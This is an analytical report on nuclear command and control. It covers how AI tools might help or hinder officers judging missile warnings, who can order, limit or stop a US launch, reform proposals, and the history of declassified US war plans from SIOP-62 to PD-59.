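Whether AI is already part of nuclear early warning depends on what counts as AI. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group on security and technology, brought together 30 officials, academics and other specialists. Its report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), says that the United States uses "classic AI", meaning if-then rules written by people, to combine early-warning data from several command centers. According to the report, the military is likely exploring machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples, but it is unclear whether the military is considering generative AI such as chatbots.

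When an officer doubts an alarm, it matters whether a written rule or a trained model produced it. In principle, somebody can trace which rule set off the alarm and see that it does not suit the case, but even experts often can't fully explain why a trained model gave a particular output.

Filtering false tracks is the clearest example of machine learning aimed at this problem. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi describes the benefits as what the software could do if it succeeds.

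In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" to merge video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the system must display data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the tools should identify objects flying close together even when the data is poor. Companies had until September 24 to reply. Those selected will demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, and a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition.

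The request is a list of capabilities the military wants, and Military Times presents it as help for missile defense rather than for nuclear command, but the same missile tracks could inform both. The request also includes alerts with a confidence score that can support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or a fully automated process. If one product can do all three, a commander can change the degree of human control by changing a setting, possibly in a crisis and without buying anything new.

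**Routing messages** with AI is more speculative. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help orders and data get through damaged or jammed networks. Their example is a Navy data link that BAE Systems is developing, but they acknowledge that BAE does not mention AI, and they infer its future use from official statements. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that Strategic Command is also setting up an "NC3 Innovation Alliance" with companies and universities. The alliance will work through research agreements, so any resulting equipment is still a long way from use in a command center.

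**Decision support** already exists as ordinary software that displays options and runs "what-if" simulations. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with people keeping authority. He also asked for data scientists and described "opportunities" to move toward adopting AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that he still wanted to build the program.

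**Adaptive targeting** means revising the list of targets as new intelligence arrives. Saltini and colleagues describe AI that would continually generate and rank strike options. Officers would review any change before forces carried it out. Saltini and colleagues read the phrase "adaptive nuclear planning" in the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review as a sign of this shift. The phrase is weak evidence of a shift toward AI, though, because Hays traces adaptive planning to the 2018 review and describes it only as a way to add tailored options to the ready-made plans.

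Saltini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that integration of advanced AI is "highly likely" to be under way. Part of their case rests on agreements that let US nuclear weapons laboratories test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those laboratories do research and look after warheads but do not run the warning centers. Other evidence suggests slower progress. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought much of the American system was too old to support AI in operations soon. Scharre and Depp (2026), who study military AI, write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues, including on NC3 cybersecurity. According to the public record, rule-based software is in service and machine learning for missile tracks is in development. Most of the other public evidence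 consists of speeches, requests and inference.

### How AI could help someone reject a warning

The usual argument for AI in early warning is that it saves time. In Blair's timeline, the report on confidence in the warning comes about three minutes after the first satellite detection. Staff then take about five minutes to reach the president and his advisers, and the briefing takes one minute. Faster analysis would mainly shorten the first three minutes. If that step took one minute instead, and every later step started two minutes earlier, a president with seven minutes to deliberate would have nine.

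That would be a useful gain for somebody waiting for a radar report, but it comes from shortening people's work rather than the computer's delay. Even if the Defense Innovation Unit cut the display time from five seconds to two, as it would like, the five minutes of telephone calls would stay the same unless the military changed how it reaches people.

Better filtering may matter more than speed, because an alarm that staff dismiss at minute two takes none of the president's time. Agahi describes two ways AI might help staff filter alarms. It could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, and it could look for odd patterns in a sensor's output that suggest a fault. Detecting faults would be especially valuable in a crisis, when staff might mistake a failed sensor for the first sign of an attack. If software could tell a failed part from jamming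 or physical damage, an officer would have a concrete reason to reject the alarm.

A filter will also discard the tracks of some real missiles. This may do little harm in a mass attack, because a filter that drops one real track in a hundred would still show about 198 of 200 incoming missiles. If only one missile is launched, the same error would hide the whole attack, and designers who fear that outcome will set the filter to let more false tracks through.

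A filter's value also depends on whether it catches errors that people miss. Suppose officers working alone identify 80 of every 100 false tracks, and a new filter also removes 80. If both catch the same 80, the other 20 still get through.

| Arrangement | Removed by the filter | Caught by officers | False tracks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Filter first, with errors unrelated to the officers' | 80 | 16 | 4 |
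| Filter first, with the same errors as the officers' | 80 | 0 | 20 |

In the best case, the filter cuts the dangerous errors by four fifths. In the worst case, it removes only the tracks that officers would have rejected anyway, which reduces their work but not the risk of a mistaken launch. A filter that relies on speed, shape and altitude could come close to the worst case if officers check the same things. One that checks whether the sensor is working properly would probably come closer to the best case.

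### How AI could remove the grounds for doubt

In the worst case in the table, the officers see only 20 false tracks instead of 100, but every one looks like a real missile. If they know that the filter works well, they have good reason to trust what it lets through, and they get little practice at rejecting tracks. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that people who depend on machines lose the skill to work without them.

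Nobody has data on a large nuclear missile attack, because none has happened. Developers can train a model on test launches, space launches, conventional missile wars and simulations, but a real attack or the next false alarm might look different. AI systems often do badly when conditions differ from those in their training data. An enemy can exploit this by feeding a model misleading examples or by making small changes to a signal that a person would not notice but that fool the software.

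Ordinary operation would not prove such a system safe either. By a standard statistical rule, if a system runs for some number of years without a serious false alarm, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number (at 95% confidence). To show that serious false alarms come less than once a century, its operators would need about 300 years without one. They can test the software much faster by replaying recorded data, but only against conditions somebody has already recorded or imagined.

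An AI model's confidence score can mislead if attacks were more common in its training data than they are in reality. The sensor in the earlier example detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Because attacks are so rare, engineers might train a model on a set of examples in which half are attacks. The model would then learn to score this sensor's alarm at 99.9%, which is correct for that mixture. On a calm day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, the same alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. An officer who saw "99.9%" on the screen and did not know about the training data would overestimate the chance of an attack by a factor of about a thousand.

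A careful team of engineers would correct for this, for example by having the software report how much more likely the readings would be in an attack than without one, and leaving the political judgment to people. But the Defense Innovation Unit's request calls for a tool that combines intelligence reports with sensor data and scores the result. If the score already reflects a crisis, an officer who adds his own sense of the crisis counts it twice. Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack that day from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. An alarm from this sensor would then have a 91% chance of being real, and counting the crisis again would raise that figure to 99%. This error would cause a leader who would launch only above 95% to launch instead of waiting.

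Combining data can also hide disagreement between sensors. If four satellites report a launch and one radar detects nothing, the system may merge their readings into a single high score. The radar reading is the best evidence that the alarm is false, and an officer could still see it on a display that showed each source separately. If the satellite and radar data pass through the same faulty software, an officer might mistake one software error for two independent confirmations.

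A program that ranks targets by threat and strategic importance could narrow the later choice of response, because its list contains only things to attack unless somebody adds the option of waiting. The same kind of program could also quickly prepare a small strike for a president who had no suitable existing plan. Which effect is stronger depends on what the designers told the program to optimize and whether the screen shows "hold fire" alongside the other options. Saltini and colleagues expect officers to be able to override the target list, but that protects against a bad target more than against the assumption that something must be attacked.

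Faster AI analysis may not give leaders more time to decide. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought it might encourage quicker decisions and leave leaders with less time than before. A commander who knows the assessment takes one minute may expect an answer by minute five. An opponent who believes the other side decides faster may hurry as well.

The workshop nevertheless classed early warning as a low-stakes use of AI, probably with the existing rule-based software in mind. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that AI outputs are less concerning when people can check them and are not pressed for time, since a missile alarm leaves little time or opportunity to check. Agahi adds that recognizing a launch is a different task from deciding whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context that the software may lack. Petrov's doubts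 in 1983 came partly from such context.

### Evidence that would show which effect is larger

The military could test whether an AI tool improves warning crews' judgment without waiting for a crisis. Crews already train on simulated attacks. Instructors could give some crews the tool and others the present system, and show both groups a mix of simulated attacks and false alarms. Some of the false alarms should be ones the software wrongly scores as near-certain attacks, because those are the cases in which a human override matters. If crews with the tool rejected more false alarms and still recognized the attacks, the tool would have improved their judgment. If they accepted more false alarms as well as more attacks, it would only have made them more willing to believe an alarm.

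Such a test would need only about 80 trials per group to detect a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of false alarms that crews reject. Detecting a change of a few percentage points would take many more. Crews who know they are in an exercise may also behave differently from crews who believe a real attack will kill them within half an hour. Published experiments on automation bias test people other than warning crews on easier tasks, so they can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size in a warning center.

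Time stamps could show whether a faster assessment gives the president more time to decide. If the assessment ends and his briefing begins two minutes earlier, and the deadline for a decision stays the same, he gains those two minutes. He does not gain them if the deadline moves earlier too, or if staff use the gap for more launch preparations. Engineers could also measure how often the filter and the crews make the same mistakes, which would show where a real system falls between the last two rows of the table.

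The Federation of American Scientists found no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3, or for comparing them with other ways to gain time. AI that speeds up analysis by two minutes might compare poorly with better telephone links, south-facing radars, keeping submarines farther from rivals' coasts, or not depending on silo missiles. Each of these would give a leader time or evidence without requiring anyone to trust an AI-generated score.

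## Who can order, reduce or stop a launch

In the United States, the president alone decides how to respond to a warning, however reliable the software behind it. Harry Truman introduced this sole authority partly to limit his generals at the end of the Second World War, according to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*. In 1948 the National Security Council put the rule in writing, leaving the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". No general can order a launch on his own authority, and the president needs nobody's agreement to order one. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

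People below the president can still slow him down or change his mind. Much of the public evidence on how they might do so comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the record of a November 2017 hearing. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, testified alongside Feaver and Brian McKeon, a lawyer who had been acting head of Pentagon policy under Barack Obama. Such testimony can establish the procedure but not how people would behave, since no president has ever sent a real launch order through this system.

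### From the briefing to the order

The president first hears of an attack in an emergency conference. His advisers there may include the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's top military officer) and the head of Strategic Command. The Congressional Research Service says he may also consult allies, depending on the crisis. He is free to ignore all of them. According to Knight-Boyle, once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command center opens a separate "decision conference" to take and authenticate an order.

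Other people have their best chance to reduce the response during the briefing on options. Each prepared option has a defined scope and duration (Kehler, 2017, *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*), so an adviser can argue for a smaller one without having to invent it. An adviser can also question whether a strike is lawful. The Congressional Research Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

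Advisers can try to persuade the president, but they have no vote. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in a 2021 memo that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command, which runs from the president through the defense secretary to the head of Strategic Command. Although the secretary is in the chain of command, he cannot veto a launch order. He may confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer in the command center can do that instead.

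The president then proves who he is with the code on his card. This checks his identity but not his judgment, so it can stop a sound order as easily as a rash one. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his card, and the FBI later recovered the card from a trash can.

The command center needs about a minute to send the order, a coded message of roughly 150 characters. The message contains the strike plan, a launch time, and the codes that crews need to authenticate the order and unlock their missiles. A later launch time might give the president time to change his mind. Kehler wrote that the president keeps the ability to end nuclear operations. But Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the hearing, said there was no way to revoke an order once the military had verified it. The two statements may describe different moments. By Blair's figures,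 ICBMs fire about two minutes after the order and submarines after fifteen. A cancellation five minutes after the order would be too late for the ICBMs but might still reach the submarines in time, though Kehler did not describe how the military would send one.

### Refusing an order

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs the armed forces, requires service members to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Like any other attack, a nuclear strike is lawful only if it serves a military need, distinguishes military targets from civilians, and causes no civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

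Kehler told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he would have applied those tests himself. If an order had skipped the usual consultation, he would have said, "I have a question about this," and "I am not ready to proceed." When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly. McKeon supposed that the president would tell the defense secretary to order the commander to proceed and, if that failed, would replace one of them. He called this a constitutional crisis. On a calm day, a refusal by the head of Strategic Command would probably delay a launch, but a determined president might get around it.

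Feaver thought it mattered most whether the president or the military started the call. An angry president who calls when no attack is under way needs the cooperation of many people, who would ask questions. If officers call him to report incoming missiles, he has only minutes to decide, and Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever he ordered.

An officer's legal power to refuse a launch order is also weaker when missiles appear to be coming, partly because time is short. Lawyers have already reviewed the prepared options, which Kehler compared to a playbook. He could still imagine saying "Wait. Stop." with little time left. But an officer who believes the warning has no obvious legal ground for refusing to retaliate, even if the alarm later turns out to be false.

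The law may permit a very large strike. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that an attack killing 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, though planners would have to show the lawyers that it would. The duty to refuse therefore protects much better against an unlawful order than against a lawful one based on a mistake. Weaver worried less about a president who orders a strike out of nowhere than about one "being erratic in a war", when it is easier to argue that a strike is legal.

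Senior officials have sometimes tried to insert themselves into the launch process. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behavior, told officers to bring any launch order to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger for approval. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, Milley told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president ordered a launch. Knight-Boyle notes that nobody further down the chain was required to follow these instructions.

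### What launch crews can do

The people who receive a launch order have almost no basis for judging it. A launch officer can check that the codes match, but from an underground bunker he can't find out why the president gave the order or whether an attack is under way. Feaver told the senators that officers presume an order to be legal if it arrives through the chain of command.

An ICBM squadron has fifty missiles and five launch crews of two officers each. Both members of a crew must turn their keys to cast one vote, and two votes are enough to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that six officers could refuse without stopping the launch, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. But four officers could block it if each belonged to a different crew, because only one crew could then vote. If every officer independently had a one-in-five chance of refusing, refusals would block the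 launch only about 6% of the time. The military can also launch the missiles from an aircraft if the underground launch centers are out of action.

One person's refusal matters more on a submarine, where firing the missiles reportedly takes four people, including the captain. A single refusal could stop all the missiles from being launched unless someone else took over that person's job.

Refusals by crews would reduce the attack, but nobody would have chosen the smaller attack that resulted. If one squadron failed to fire, the rest of the plan would go ahead, and the country under attack could not tell that some Americans had held back. To limit a war, a smaller response has to look deliberate to the enemy.

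### What locks prevent

Since the 1960s the United States has fitted weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that block the firing mechanism until someone enters the right code. According to Feaver, they protected weapons deployed near potential battlefields, where someone might steal one or try to use it without authority. Sensors inside a warhead keep it from detonating unless it has gone through the spin, gravity and changes in altitude of an intended flight, so dropping it will not set it off. ICBM crews receive their unlocking codes with the launch order, which should keep them from firing on their own initiative.

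Whoever controls the codes can use the locks to stop the people who handle the weapons from launching them, but those people cannot use the locks to stop the president, because the codes are sent with his order. The locks also do not give him the option of a smaller attack.

Even against unauthorized use, locks depend on the people who manage the codes. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about. He considers the rules for handling codes more important than the hardware, and the people who follow those rules more important than either.

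### Launch authority in six other countries

Other governments have published much less about their procedures. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) covers the authority to use nuclear weapons in each nuclear-armed state. The table below compares six of these states by how many people must agree to a launch and whether any of those people can make the response smaller. The second column draws on official texts and statements, including Russia's 2024 deterrence policy, India's 2003 nuclear doctrine and Pakistan's 2010 law on its command authority. The third column contains what outsiders infer or report.

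| Country | Who decides, officially | What is inferred or reported | Evidence of a smaller response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president | The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff also have command briefcases; analysts disagree on whether either must take part | Policy keeps the scale of any nuclear use unpredictable |
| China | The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the nuclear forces | Xi's consent is probably essential; it is unclear whether anyone else's is | No published options |
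| France | The president | The head of the armed forces passes on the order and might question it | Doctrine allows a single nuclear warning strike |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | The head of the armed forces might resist an order he thought improper | The government's 1998 defense review called for a limited-strike option |
| India | A Political Council chaired by the prime minister | Its members are probably senior ministers; how they would vote is unclear | Doctrine promises "massive" retaliation |
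| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, with ministers and service chiefs | Members reportedly seek consensus and then vote; the army probably has the most influence | Short-range weapons make smaller strikes possible |

On paper, one person can order a launch in the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. India and Pakistan each assign the decision to a council, and China assigns it to a commission, though the chairman may dominate it. A group includes more people who could argue for delay or a smaller strike, but only if they can meet in time, and missiles fired between India and Pakistan would arrive within minutes.

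None of these official texts gives anyone else the right to replace the leader's chosen strike with a smaller one. Any smaller response comes from the plans and weapons the leader already has, such as the French warning strike. India's promise of massive retaliation discourages a smaller response, though its council could presumably depart from the doctrine. Britain and Russia have arrangements in case their leaders die in an attack.

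### Adding a second official

In a 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues for involving more people because there would be time to do so in the vast majority of scenarios. At the Senate hearing, Tom Udall asked why a second person, such as the vice president, should not have to approve a first strike when everyone else in the nuclear chain of command works under a two-person rule.

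The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that, unless the country is under attack, the defense secretary must certify that a launch order is valid and the attorney general must certify that it is legal. A bill by Representative Scott Peters would have the defense secretary certify any first-strike order to Congress.

Knight-Boyle objects that the defense secretary, whom the president appoints, may be a weak check, and that giving any unelected official a veto over the commander in chief is constitutionally doubtful. Knight-Boyle adds that the second official might be dead or out of reach, and that officials would have to agree on whether an attack was under way, since the certification rules don't apply during one.

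A consent rule that applied during an attack would block some justified launches as well as mistaken ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a president would launch in response to 20% of serious false alarms and 80% of real attacks. If a second official with the same record, judging independently, also had to consent, they would launch in response to 4% of false alarms and 64% of real attacks. Two people looking at the same warning data are unlikely to judge independently, so both reductions would be smaller.

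Requiring the defense secretary's consent makes it easier to prevent a launch, but it doesn't create a smaller option. The secretary might use his veto to bargain for a smaller strike, if planners had prepared one and there was time for a second discussion. He could also veto a smaller response that the president wanted.

### A vote in Congress

The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike before it is launched. Markey and Lieu argue that such a strike is plainly an act of war, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. McKeon told the senators that a war the United States started against a nuclear-armed state would already need authorization from Congress.

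It is hard to define who started a war. McKeon thought the president would be justified in acting without a vote in Congress if enemy missiles were on launchpads and good intelligence showed they were about to be fired at the United States. Other cases come gradually closer to preventive war, which he thought would need a vote. Knight-Boyle adds that the bill doesn't account for a war already under way, and that presidents often use force without asking Congress.

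A vote in Congress would protect the choice to hold fire when the United States is considering a first strike and has time to debate it. It would do little about a false alarm, because a president who believes the alarm thinks the enemy has already attacked. Congress might in principle authorize only a limited strike, but the president would still need a suitable plan.

Markey and Lieu reintroduced their bill in January 2025 as S. 192 and H.R. 669, and Peters introduced his, H.R. 3564, that May. The Congressional Research Service lists these bills but reports no vote on any. Dumbacher writes that few members have signed on to legislation limiting first strikes and that it seems unlikely to advance. The 2025 bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027. The Congressional Research Service also lists older bills on no first use and on notifying Congress before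 a launch, but these were already in its 2024 edition and expired with an earlier Congress.

Lawmakers have given more attention to other ways to reduce nuclear risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) describes hearings on arms control and provisions in the annual defense bills that would require reports and briefings. None of the measures it describes would change who can order a launch.

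### Giving up launch on warning

William Perry, a former defense secretary, and the arms control advocate Tom Collina want to end the option to launch on warning. They argue that deterrence does not require an immediate response and that a president should have as much time as possible to decide. A president who waits until the warheads should have landed will know whether the alarm was false. Waiting preserves the president's ability to reject a warning and hold fire. It could also give planners time to prepare a smaller response, if the president survives and can still communicate.

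Defenders of the current posture reply that the president can already wait, and that being able to launch either promptly or after a delay strengthens deterrence. Weaver argues that launch on warning matters only in a large surprise attack, because in a crisis the military would send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert. The president would then have more options left if the ICBMs were destroyed. Knight-Boyle answers that an enemy might see those precautions as preparations to attack.

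In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning while keeping the ability to do it, according to *Statement of Brian P. McKeon* (McKeon, 2017).

Another proposal is to "decide under attack". The president would order retaliation while the incoming missiles were in flight, but the forces would wait until a set hour to carry it out. The order would stand if he died, and if he could cancel it before that hour, he could undo a mistake. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the proposal because of its effects on deterrence and on allies who rely on American protection.

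### Lowering alert levels

Giving up launch on warning would change the plans, but a president could reverse that decision in a crisis. Perry and Collina would also take the ICBMs off alert, so that no one could launch them within minutes, even on a president's order.

Weaver objects that the Minuteman's guidance system was built to run continuously. When crews switch it off for maintenance, it often fails to restart properly, so nobody knows how much of the force would return to alert or how soon. He also fears that the United States and Russia would race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, and that whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. Podvig's proposal for covert changes in alert status is meant to avoid that problem by keeping each side unsure of the other's readiness.

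Lower alert levels protect the decision to hold fire only for the weapons they cover. A president could still order submarines to launch, but would have fewer weapons available for a smaller response until crews had restored the ICBMs to higher alert.

Feaver suggests gaining time through missile defense instead. If interceptors could stop an incoming attack, the president could consult his advisers before responding. That seems more plausible against a few North Korean missiles than against a large Russian attack. Knight-Boyle also warns that rivals could build more missiles to overwhelm the defenses.

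Planning, as well as time, makes a smaller response easier to order. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that Strategic Command has worked for decades to shorten the time it needs to design a new strike. When he was its commander, he occasionally had his staff work through situations that their planning guidance didn't cover.

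## What declassified war plans show about smaller responses

A president with only minutes to decide depends on prepared options, so old war plans show how small a response past presidents could have ordered. The fullest public record of those plans comes from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified government papers. Its collections are strongest for 1960 to 1980. No complete war plan is public, and officials still censor many target lists and casualty estimates.

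### One plan, to be carried out whole

In 1960 the United States merged the nuclear plans of its separate commands into a Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) uses military papers to describe it. If the United States struck first with all its forces, it would send more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. If it retaliated with only the bombers and missiles on high alert, it would send 1,706 weapons to 725 targets.

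Fred Kaplan, who read the navy's file before the government reclassified it, found estimates that the alert force would kill 175 million Russians and Chinese and that the full force would kill 285 million. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives a lower estimate, which includes 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, whose countries might have had no part in starting the war.

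By Kaplan's account, General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China wasn't fighting. General Thomas Power, who ran both Strategic Air Command and the planning staff, said he hoped nobody would think of it, because "it would really screw up the plan". The written procedures allowed for withholding some strikes, but Shoup thought the wording was too weak to rely on.

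Power had a technical reason. The first strikes would destroy air defenses and open corridors for later bombers, so sparing one set of targets could expose aircraft on their way to another. Redoing the plan in a crisis would also have been slow. Strategic Air Command had argued that it should be in charge of targeting partly because of its computers, but a navy inquiry found that the computers did less than 5% of the work.

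The rigidity was partly deliberate. In 1959 General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called for nuclear operations "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible", with little need for communications once war began. Dwight Eisenhower also insisted that the first strike be simultaneous. When his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, reported on the resulting plan, Eisenhower said it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". The plan was still in place when he left office two months later.

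Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, visited the planners in February 1961 and worried about "fantastic" levels of fallout. The planners assigned several weapons to a target so that at least one would get through. If four weapons each have a 75% chance of arriving, about what the planners assumed for the alert force, three will arrive on average.

Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, told McNamara how much of the attack came from the required certainty of destruction. Lowering it from 90% to 70% would halve the forces needed, and raising it to 99% would double them. A simple formula gives the same answer. If each weapon has an independent chance *k* of destroying its target, the number needed to reach a probability *P* is:

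*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *k*)

Compared with a 90% damage requirement, a 70% requirement takes 52% as many weapons and a 99% requirement takes exactly twice as many, whatever the value of *k*. Lowering the requirement would therefore have allowed a much smaller attack on the same targets. But the Joint Chiefs had fixed the damage criteria in advance, and the president had no option that relaxed them.

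The chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed John Kennedy on the plan in September 1961 and called it the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). Kennedy's best-known reaction to nuclear planning, "And we call ourselves the human race", came after a different briefing, on likely death tolls, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

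Kennedy's administration also sought a smaller nuclear option for the Berlin crisis. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) summarizes White House aide Carl Kaysen's proposal to replace the plan's opening attack with a small surprise attack on Soviet intercontinental forces. Although limited, this option was for starting a nuclear war rather than showing restraint in one.

### Five choices, all of them massive

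The revised plan, SIOP-63, came into force in August 1962, according to the transcribed text of Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). It let a president order attacks on military targets only and made it easier to leave out particular countries. One insider nonetheless called it "five choices for massive retaliation". The basic options lasted until the mid-1970s, and *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) gives their size in 1971.

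| When the United States fires | Targets | Weapons | Installations attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nuclear forces and high command posts outside cities | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| First | The same, plus other military forces outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| First | All of these, plus nuclear forces in cities and most urban industry | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| In retaliation | Nuclear and other military targets outside cities | 3,200 | 2,100 |
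| In retaliation | All categories, including cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |

A retaliating president had two options, and the smaller used 80% as many weapons as the larger. He could shrink either with "withholds", each of which removed a prepared group of targets. For example, he could spare the command posts in Moscow so that someone there could still negotiate, or leave out a whole country. The largest planned attack on China used about 600 weapons, so removing China from the 4,000-weapon option would have left roughly 3,400.

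By 1973 the smallest option in the SIOP had shrunk to 2,500 warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. Regional commanders had separate plans for using a few weapons, and their staffs could draw up others. But no national policy defined what a limited strike was supposed to achieve.

### Nixon, Kissinger and the two-year wait

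Richard Nixon received his first briefing on the plan a week after taking office in January 1969. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, thought nobody would believe a threat to carry it out. Kissinger called it the "horror strategy" and feared that a president with no smaller plan would be paralyzed in a crisis.

The military was slow to help. The Joint Chiefs reported in 1969 that the plan was fine and that changes would weaken it. When Kissinger visited Strategic Air Command the next year, its officers hid some parts of the plan from him. A Pentagon study found that the command centers could carry out a prepared attack but were not robust enough to run a limited nuclear war.

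In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which ordered a wide range of limited options. A memo to him, printed in the Foreign Relations of the United States volume *National Security Policy*, acknowledged that no president had previously given guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict. The director of the Joint Staff had predicted that new options would take up to two years. A later Pentagon memo to the president, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242*, still described the limited plans as "being prepared". SIOP-5, the first main war plan based on the new guidance, took effect in early 1976, seven years after Nixon's first briefing.

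Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, explained the new attack options in a 1977 report. Brzezinski passed it on to the president in *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*. Major Attack Options were the massive strikes. Selected Attack Options covered subsets of those targets but were still generally large. Limited Nuclear Options were small, prepared attacks on fixed targets, and Regional Nuclear Options were aimed at an advancing army and its supplies. Planners kept the limited and regional options outside the SIOP.

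From about 1976, a president could order a small strike that staff had prepared under a national policy, which no earlier president could do. Plans for a full-scale war changed much less. The new guidance changed the aim from killing people to wrecking the enemy's political, economic and military power, but analysts found that this cut expected Soviet deaths by only about 2%, because the institutions behind that power were in the cities.

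Brown also admitted that planners had designed most small options to be useful on the battlefield. They found it much harder to predict which strike would persuade a government to stop. No one had worked out how the president, diplomats and commanders would coordinate during a limited nuclear war. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him that the procedure was "not very realistic" and that the exercises NSDM-242 called for had never taken place.

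### PD-59 and improvised targeting

Carter replaced NSDM-242 in July 1980 with Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59). Its supporters wanted commanders to find a target with new reconnaissance systems, strike it, check the damage and decide again, an approach they called "look-shoot-look". The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) traces the argument over the directive. Brzezinski's military aide, William Odom, would have liked to scrap the SIOP, but kept a section on prepared options so as not to "shock" the officers who ran it.

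In May 1980, Odom and Welch sent Brzezinski a draft (*Nuclear Employment PD*, 1980). It called for smaller "sub-options" that a president could choose one after another, a larger reserve force, and staff who could write new plans at short notice. Pentagon planners meanwhile worked on "building blocks", groups of targets that could be attacked separately or combined into a bigger strike. One official asked how many options a president could "be expected to understand", which is a real limit when the decision may take only minutes. After a drill in 1977, Carter had already asked for a shorter checklist to replace the thick handbook of options.

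It is unclear what PD-59 let a president order. Brown issued detailed guidance in October 1980, but Ronald Reagan replaced the directive a year later. Odom later wrote that "little or nothing of consequence was done" to pursue the change. The improvised strikes also depended on satellites and communications surviving the start of a nuclear war.

### Recent guidance and low-yield weapons

George W. Bush's administration again asked for plans that would avoid an "all-or-nothing" response and for the ability to develop new options rapidly. Under the guidance Joe Biden approved in 2024, planners were to use non-nuclear forces where feasible to support nuclear deterrence, according to its unclassified summary. These texts show that the aim has lasted, but they don't give the size of the smallest option or the time needed to prepare a new one.

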